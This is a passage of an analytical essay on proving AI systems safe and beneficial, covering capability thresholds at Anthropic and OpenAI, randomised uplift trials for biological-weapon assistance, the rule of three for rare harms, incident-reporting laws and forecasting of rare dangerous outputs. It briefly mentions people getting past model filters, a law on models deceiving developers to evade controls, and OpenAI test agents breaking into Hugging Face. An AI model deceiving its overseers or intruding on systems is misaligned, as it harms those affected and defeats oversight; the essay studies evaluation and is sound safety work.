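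The protections included filters that block a narrow class of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic was mistaken about the danger, the consequences were moderate. The filters would sometimes block a legitimate question and use extra computing power, but the company could remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Presuming a hazard is much easier to justify when it leads a company to add a filter than when it keeps a useful product off the market.

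OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra in August 2026. Under its rules, a model has a Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI still said only that the model "may have" the capability, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs remained on hold.

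On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If it had waited for proof before acting, it would have worked on the model for more than three weeks under weaker controls.

The finding also meant that OpenAI could no longer justify release by arguing that Astra might be harmless. It argued instead that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release two days later. This argument is also a claim to have excluded a hazard, but OpenAI did not express "sufficiently" as a probability. As with ASL-3, the company set the threshold and judged that its own safeguards met it, an arrangement that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise.

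### Countless uses and finite tests

Developers of general chatbots could rightly object that their tools have too many uses for anyone to prove the benefit of the tool as a whole. Nobody demanded such proof for word processors or search engines. Researchers could give a random half of a large group access to a chatbot and compare the two halves' income or health a year later, but an average gain could hide serious harm from one use, such as advice about medicines.

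But a seller can prove the particular benefits it advertises. If a company says its chatbot helps people decide whether to see a doctor, investigators can test that claim. Proof matters less where users can see whether the tool works and bear the consequences if it doesn't, as when someone asks for help with a birthday speech. Even then their judgement may be poor. The programmers in METR's study mistakenly thought AI had saved them time. Where a mistake could do serious harm before the user notices it, the seller should have evidence that the tool works before offering it.

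The corresponding objection to hazard exclusion is that no finite test can exclude a hazard. This is correct if "exclude" means showing that something can never happen, because a disaster could always follow the last test. A hazard-exclusion test therefore needs a more modest claim that specifies a limit, a period and a set of conditions, such as fewer than 2 extra errors per 100 patients over a year in clinics like these. Investigators can establish such a claim with ordinary statistics, but for very rare events they would need far more observations than they could collect.

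Attackers are a harder problem because they do not behave like a random sample. Developers can also miss failures that involve no attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

Anthropic's decisions suggest that developers can sometimes exclude a hazard. If they never could, they would have to apply the strictest safeguards to every model, and their tests would be pointless. Anthropic's staff judged that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, and they had difficulty only with a stronger model. They reported that the closer a model is to the threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. Such judgements are more reliable for a model that fails easy proxy tasks than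 for one that passes most of the hard ones, though they are not statistical bounds.

### Risks to people who are not users

A patient who takes a medicine gets both its benefits and its side effects, and can refuse it. With AI, one group may get the benefit while another bears the risk. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used an algorithm that falsely accused people of fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. US law recognises such people to some extent, since product liability lets someone injured by a defective product sue without having bought or used it. But Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that no such case over defective software had ended in a verdict for the injured person.

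The law allows benefits to offset some harms. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. But considering only the total benefits and harms can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a model prevented 1,000 deaths a year among its users through better medical advice, while criminals used it to cause 100 deaths a year among other people. The model would save a net 900 lives a year. If the 100 deaths all occurred in a town of 100,000, each resident would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times Starr's upper bound for nuclear power. The risk would be one in a million if the deaths were spread across 100 million people. An average of 100 deaths a year could also mean one attack each century that kills 10,000 people.

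Starr distinguishes *individual risk*, one person's yearly chance of dying, from *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. A regulator could set a limit on each and consider benefits only when both risks are below their limits. This would give some protection to people who never agreed to the risk, however much others gained. The rule would still allow some risk to bystanders. Most countries allow cars, which kill pedestrians, but legislatures, not car makers, set the speed limits.

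The two groups can also overlap. OpenAI argues that models skilled at hacking should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and it initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The model might then make a hospital's patients safer, even if none of them ever used it. But a developer who cites this benefit to justify a risk to other people should have to prove the benefit, for example by showing that hospitals fix the flaws faster than criminals exploit them.

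## Randomised trials of harmful assistance

A criminal who wants a clinic's records might get them without AI by following online guides. Testing a model by itself can't show how much it would improve his chances. *Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it, and uplift trials measure it by randomising who gets the model.

An uplift trial has the same basic design as a clinical trial, with the model in place of the drug.

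| Element | Trial of a drug | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Patients with the disease | Stand-ins for attackers, often students |
| Control group | A placebo or the usual treatment | Usually internet search without AI |
| Endpoint | Recovery or survival | Success at a harmless task, or experts' ratings of a written plan |
| Blinding | Often neither patients nor doctors know who got the drug | Participants know whether they have a model, but graders need not |
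| Preregistration | Investigators publish their plan beforehand | The same, unless the plan would itself help attackers |

The endpoint, meaning the outcome a trial measures, is the hardest part to copy from medicine. Investigators testing a heart drug can count heart attacks, but researchers studying harmful assistance may not ask volunteers to release a virus, so they have to use a harmless proxy task. Medical investigators use proxies too, such as blood pressure, but a later trial can show whether people whose blood pressure falls have fewer heart attacks. Researchers cannot run a later trial to check whether people who do better on the proxy task are also more likely to succeed with a real weapon.

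Keeping AI from a control group is also harder than withholding a drug. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them in 2025. One expected much more cheating than in drug trials, because people in the control group can rarely get an experimental drug but can easily open a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, adds that search engines now include AI answers and that participants who know each other may share what they learn. These problems make the two groups more alike, so researchers would tend to underestimate uplift.

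### A trial in a laboratory

Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It wasn't clear whether such a model could help a beginner do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this. Active Site, which ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest of its kind in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

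The investigators recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The investigators gave 77 of them internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before randomisation.

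Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The tasks used unrelated materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. The investigators registered the main endpoint before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. After the trial, while still unaware of the group assignments, they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus because they had supplied too little material for participants to meet the original one. Four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

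Four of the 77 people with access to AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely.

The 95 per cent interval for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. It includes both 1 (no effect) and 2, so the trial does not establish that the models helped, but it doesn't exclude a doubling of novices' success either. The interval for the main endpoint is wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. Since both intervals end at 2.62, the trial is fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase, at least for novices with those models. Whether that is reassuring depends on the largest increase a regulator would accept.

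Some results suggested a modest benefit. Participants with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps were not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Of those with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on four tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so chance could have produced one such result.

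The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked about assembling DNA. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but chose the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, participants with models thought the models were less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

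### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models would finish the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Outside forecasters also guessed too high, at 12 and 27 per cent respectively.

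A common formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂. For a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317 people in each group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase and would require about 250 in each group. They calculated that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

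The table gives the approximate number per group for larger effects too, using a two-sided test.

| Rise in the success rate | 80 per cent power | 95 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| Double, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent | 317 | 526 |
| Triple, from 6.6 to 19.8 per cent | 99 | 164 |
| Fivefold, from 6.6 to 33 per cent | 32 | 53 |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95 per cent power, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It also recommends making a trial large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an increase of that size, but the threshold may be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold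 uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would require a trial about seven times as large as the one in Boston.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, instead recommends giving up on statistical power and describing in detail how AI changes the way people work. Its reasoning is that regulators do not yet need one unambiguous answer. Such descriptions are valuable, as the observations about wrong materials in Hong and colleagues' trial show. But a developer deciding whether to release a model does need an answer, and it can't learn from a description of how people work whether their success rate has doubled.

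### Written tasks

Novices have gained much more from AI on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The team came from Oxford, Berkeley, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks, each in only one of these two conditions.

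Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. These experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

This is strong evidence of some uplift on such tasks, but the size of the effect is less certain. The ten people in the first group switched between conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The largest gain the team highlights on any one task set was about fourfold, so 4.16 is probably not a simple average of the gains.

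Other researchers report their results as odds, which can make an effect look bigger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible virology protocol than people with only the internet. If 10 per cent of the internet group succeeded, this would mean that 34 per cent of the model group did, or 3.4 times the internet group's rate.

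Anthropic has run trials in which novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of earlier studies, which lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The table also lists a laboratory pilot with eight people. Paskov and colleagues complain that Anthropic has left important details of its methods out of its published results for safety reasons. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much of the difference between the two models is due to chance.

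Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of written plans. They recruited 527 people with little or no specialist training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with ordinary internet search. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. They judged between 19 per cent (biology) and 69 per cent (chemistry) of the model's help to be of expert standard. But the plans improved enough to pass the team's threshold for uplift only in the radiological field. Scoring the model's help alone would have suggested a danger in all four fields. The model's developer added safety training and updated its filters, and the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

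Not every written trial has found an effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, neither of which found a statistically significant uplift. Both tested much older models.

In late 2026, the developers of a new model called Beam ran a trial that was too small to support their conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, an existing model, "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how ten people worked on a plan with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. The developers hid the models' names so that participants could not tell which one they had, which is possible when both groups use AI. The comparison makes sense for a developer who wants to know what its release would add to the risk from existing models. But nobody worked without AI, so the trial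 could not show how much either model helped.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

A likely reason for the gap between Zhang and colleagues' results and those of Hong and colleagues is that a model can produce a written answer by itself, and the novice only has to copy it. The gap can't be due to newer models, because participants in both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, much as in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every uplift trial to test the AI alone as well, to show how much of a participant's success comes from the model.

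Laboratory work also requires people to handle liquids without contaminating them and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The popularity of YouTube among Hong and colleagues' participants suggests that beginners learn these skills better by watching than by reading. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. An early mistake in a laboratory procedure can spoil everything that follows, whereas a wrong answer in a written test loses only one mark.

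A small effect could also matter more when a procedure has several stages. If there were three independent stages and a novice had a 40 per cent chance of passing each, about 6 per cent of novices would finish. If a model raised the chance at each stage to 50 per cent, about 12.5 per cent would finish, twice as many. Real stages aren't independent, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, and Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a modest gain on each task could still produce a larger gain overall.

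Their trial also left out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. CSIS likewise distinguishes uplift in writing a protocol from completing the biological work. A large effect on written work means that one obstacle is smaller. How much this matters depends on whether lack of knowledge was stopping the attacker.

### Proposals for better trials

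Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, much as a hazard-exclusion test does. They also object to strict corrections for testing many outcomes at once, because these can hide a real danger.

Gupta and colleagues used such a correction. They also required a significant improvement both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised a plan they had written without AI. These rules make false alarms unlikely but make it easier to miss a real uplift, especially with only about 45 people in most groups.

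*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws partly on the medical standards CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, sets a significance level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims instead of the usual 5 per cent. The stricter level is sensible when a company claims its product helps people, but in a test for a hazard it would let more dangerous models through unless researchers recruited more participants. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 540 people in each group, compared with 317 at the 5 per cent level.

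Vaccaro and colleagues also propose checking proxies by measuring how similar tasks are and testing whether success at one predicts success at similar ones. They suggest that a proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in new data. That is a low threshold, since three-quarters could remain unexplained. Researchers would also still have to extrapolate to a dangerous task that nobody can run.

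The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had more practical suggestions. Developers could guarantee that a model will not change during a trial. Investigators could lend the control group computers that block AI, as Hong and colleagues did, and let participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty. Investigators could also measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, since someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from it.

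### Objections to uplift trials

Some critics think that trials with novices study the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. An attacker who already has money, materials and a laboratory may lack only the help that a model can give. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. No trial with undergraduates could settle that question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang (2026), reports Anthropic's statement and proposes that evaluators specify the attacker's skill, funds, time and other attributes before they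 begin.

Trials with novices are still useful, because there are many more novices than experts and a model that made them capable would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. A bigger problem is that an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a model made one novice in a thousand able to build a weapon. A group of 77 would have only a 7 per cent chance of including such a person, and even then one extra success would barely change the average. Paid students may also give up sooner than someone with a strong motive and years to spare.

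Results also go out of date. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the trial's last weeks. Developers have since released much stronger models, and people have had more practice using AI. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but for an uplift trial they have to recruit new participants. To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. These predictions would be weak because there are so few trials to base them on, and the laboratory trial shows that good benchmark scores can be very misleading.

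Finally, much of the evidence is secret. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees. The studies' researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of where a model helped most could guide an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes confidentially register each trial's plan and review its methods before anyone collects data. This would prevent a developer from quietly changing the endpoint after seeing the results, but the public would have to trust the institute to report any change.

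## Rare catastrophes and the limits of observation

In the Boston laboratory trial, about one novice in fifteen finished the core tasks without AI, and the trial was still too small to detect a doubling of that rate. Many of the harms people fear from AI are thousands of times rarer. A trial of ordinary size would probably record none of them, even if the system could cause them.

Some rare harms recur. Suppose that once in every million conversations, a symptom chatbot wrongly reassures someone who is having a heart attack. The mistakes would happen to different people at different times, so somebody could count them and work out a rate, as governments do with road deaths. An epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help might never happen, or might happen once and kill tens of thousands of people. We would learn very little by waiting for one, because ten years without such an epidemic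 would still be compatible with a risk of 26 per cent a year. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for a catastrophe was 1 in 10 million per year, and confirming from the record alone that the risk was below that limit would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe.

### The rule of three

Both figures follow from a calculation about events that have not yet happened. Let *p* be the chance of harm in one use, and suppose testers observe *n* independent uses without any harm. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

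(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution for small medical studies, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Rewriting this as (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The left side is close to −*np* when *p* is small, and the right side is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This result is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation had a complication rate of zero.

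The table's last column shows how many people could still come to harm each week at each bound if 1.2 billion people used a chatbot once a week.

| Uses without harm | Upper bound on the rate | Weekly harms at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such bounds out of caution may make worse decisions. For example, a device with no failures in 300 uses has a bound of 1 in 100, while one with a single failure in 3,000 uses has a bound of about 1 in 630. A hospital that chose by the bounds would buy the second device, even if long experience with similar products gave it good reason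 to trust the first. The paper recommends combining the data with whatever else is known. This is sound advice where such experience exists, but a new kind of AI has little of it.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as the one for airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

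They calculated how much confidence a tester could gain from a perfect record. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the tester had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will last another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 that it will last another million. The tester would have to watch a billion hours without failure to have a 50 per cent chance of a billion more, which would take one computer about 114,000 years.

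Littlewood and Strigini then considered other evidence that might fill the gap. A company could point to its past successes, but even if its methods had worked on all ten of ten similar products, the same kind of calculation would give an 11 in 12 chance of success with the next. Separate teams could each write a version of a program, so that one version would catch another's mistakes. In experiments this helped less than engineers had hoped, because the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A developer who uses one language model to check another may have the same trouble. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining this evidence would raise confidence somewhat, but not nearly enough.

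They concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability before long use, even if a program had it. They did not conclude that such programs were unsafe. The switches in the US Bell telephone network reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

The more useful part of their paper is about how to avoid needing such proof. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. About 30,000 trials without a failure could support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and separate safety equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. A hospital could treat AI similarly. If a chatbot advises on insulin, a simple pump with a fixed maximum dose would keep one bad answer from being fatal.

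AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can generate 3 million test conversations by machine. But those conversations would support the 1 in a million bound only if they resembled what real patients write. Someone would also have to grade the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, it would produce about 3,000 false alarms, which people would have to separate from any real failures.

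### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

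Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent lower, investigators would need about 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the fleet would take 500 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without a death, which was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

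Injuries were easier to test for because they were about 70 times as common as deaths. If the cars injured no one, 3.9 million miles would have been enough, and the fleet could have driven them in two months. In practice the cars would injure some people, so the test would need far more miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars' injury rate was 20 per cent lower than human drivers', investigators would need about 161 million miles, which would take the fleet more than seven years. Kalra and Paddock considered such comparisons impractical unless the cars were at least 25 per cent better than human drivers. Few injuries might also indicate few deaths, but only if the same faults cause both.

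Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended simulations, tests of difficult situations and small pilot schemes, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. They expected some uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale. Evidence would then accumulate faster, since 10,000 cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days.

### What deployment can reveal

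The numbers are more striking for software that people can download in a minute. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one person per million *user-weeks* (one user-week is one person using it for a week). A one-week trial with 3,000 people would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including at least one case. With 1.2 billion weekly users, there would be 1,200 cases every week. Those users would take about 25 minutes to accumulate the 3 million user-weeks needed to support the 1 in a million bound.

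No trial could match this, but the developer would learn about the 1,200 people only if someone noticed the harm and connected it with the chatbot. Among so many users, thousands will have heart attacks in any week whatever the chatbot tells them, so nobody would notice a few hundred more in the total.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of whether an inhaled painkiller already in use damages the liver. The investigators planned to follow 1,250 patients because, by the rule of three, finding no liver problems would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases among such patients, so they added comparison groups, including one of 10,000 people. A chatbot's developer would likewise need to know how often similar people who did not use the chatbot came to harm.

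### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that each use is an independent draw from the uses that matter and that someone will notice any harm, but both assumptions often fail for AI.

Suppose 100 people have 30 conversations each with a chatbot, and none comes to harm. If the chatbot fails because it misunderstands a certain dialect, the testers have sampled 100 people rather than 3,000 independent conversations, and the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 person in 33. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a single bad update could cause them to give wrong advice to millions of people on the same day, even if every earlier day had been free of trouble.

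Harm can also be delayed or hidden. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If their method would have found only one harm in ten, 3,000 cases with no observed harm give an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of harm, instead of 1 in 1,000. If the harm takes two years to appear and they followed patients for three months, the cases give no bound on its rate.

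Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation than any of the above. The bound applies to the mix of people who used the system during the test. Three million harmless conversations with ordinary customers are almost no evidence about an attacker, who can search for the one request in a billion that works and then repeat it. An attacker can also wait until the defenders are busy.

Even without these problems, the method would be of little use for a one-off catastrophe. Road safety officials can learn from a fatal crash and prevent the next one. A society that lost tens of thousands of people to an engineered virus would learn that its estimate had been too low, but only after the harm the estimate was meant to prevent.

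### Reports about drugs, devices and AI

Analysts at drug regulators search reports of suspected side effects for *signals*, meaning patterns that deserve investigation. For example, liver damage might make up 5 per cent of the reports about one drug but 1 per cent of those about others. Analysts cannot calculate how common a side effect is from these reports, because they don't know how many cases went unreported and often don't know how many people took the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, under regulatory guidance, companies should not use such reports to estimate a side effect's frequency. If the side effect never occurred in the trials, they should use the rule of three. This can exaggerate the risk. If the trials included only 3,000 people, a reaction that affects 1 patient in a million would be listed as possibly affecting 1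 in 1,000.

US law requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would probably kill or seriously injure someone.

People report far fewer incidents than they see. In a survey of US hospitals by Farley and colleagues, 86 per cent said that doctors filed few or no incident reports. Filling in a form takes time, and doctors may doubt that anyone will act on it. Road crashes leave more visible evidence, but Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true rate is 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate of 190. A patient may never learn that the AI advice she followed was wrong, and a clinic may not know which model wrote it.

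Lawmakers have now put some reporting duties on AI developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
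- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Makers of AI systems in the Act's high-risk category will have similar duties, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

A California law in force since January 2026 gives frontier model developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception makes catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.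 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours for reporting.

Governments should learn of dramatic failures sooner under these laws. The laws will do much less to reveal a chatbot that wrongly reassures one person in a million, because its developer must discover the harm before reporting it. A count of incidents is also little help in estimating their rate unless developers disclose how much people use their models.

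### Near misses and precursors

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so investigators can instead count the events that might lead to one. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a dangerous prescription that a pharmacist catches. A *precursor* is any earlier step on the way to the harm. Both are more common than the harm, so investigators can learn from them sooner. For example, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators got records to study without a catastrophe.

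Turning such counts into a probability is harder. Suppose monitors find that 200 people a year get past a model's filters and obtain serious help with making a dangerous virus. If 1 in 100 of them could make it, and 1 in 50 of those would release it, the expected number of releases is 200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. Only the 200 comes from counting, and if each of the other two numbers could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from four releases a year to one every 2,500 years. The steps may not be independent either, because people clever enough to get past the filters are probably better than average in the laboratory.

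The count is still useful, because a rise from 200 to 2,000 would give the developer good reason to act even without knowing the probability of a release. But monitors can count only the precursors they have thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A careful attacker also tries to leave no near misses to find. Near misses are therefore a better guide to accidents in a familiar system, such as a hospital pharmacy, than to deliberate attacks.

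Some researchers look for precursors inside the test itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. If it refuses 999 times in 1,000 and gives dangerous instructions once, an ordinary test with one attempt would probably record a pass. They call this 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous answer the question's *elicitation probability*. A simple count of failures would treat a question with a probability of 1 in 1,000 the same as one with a probability of 1 in a billion, though only the first is a warning.

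They used the riskiest questions in a small test to predict the riskiest one in a much larger set. For each question, they converted the elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of the riskiest single question, they underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time.

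This method can extract much more information from a test with no failures than the rule of three can. However, Jones and colleagues assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers would not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also made reliable forecasts, using 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the risk from the rest. But the set consisted of 309 requests in 25 wordings each, and the researchers split it at random, so most of the remaining requests were rewordings of ones already in the test. An attacker with a new idea would be harder to forecast. These forecasts also cover only dangerous answers, which are one step towards a catastrophe, and do not reduce the uncertainty about the later steps.

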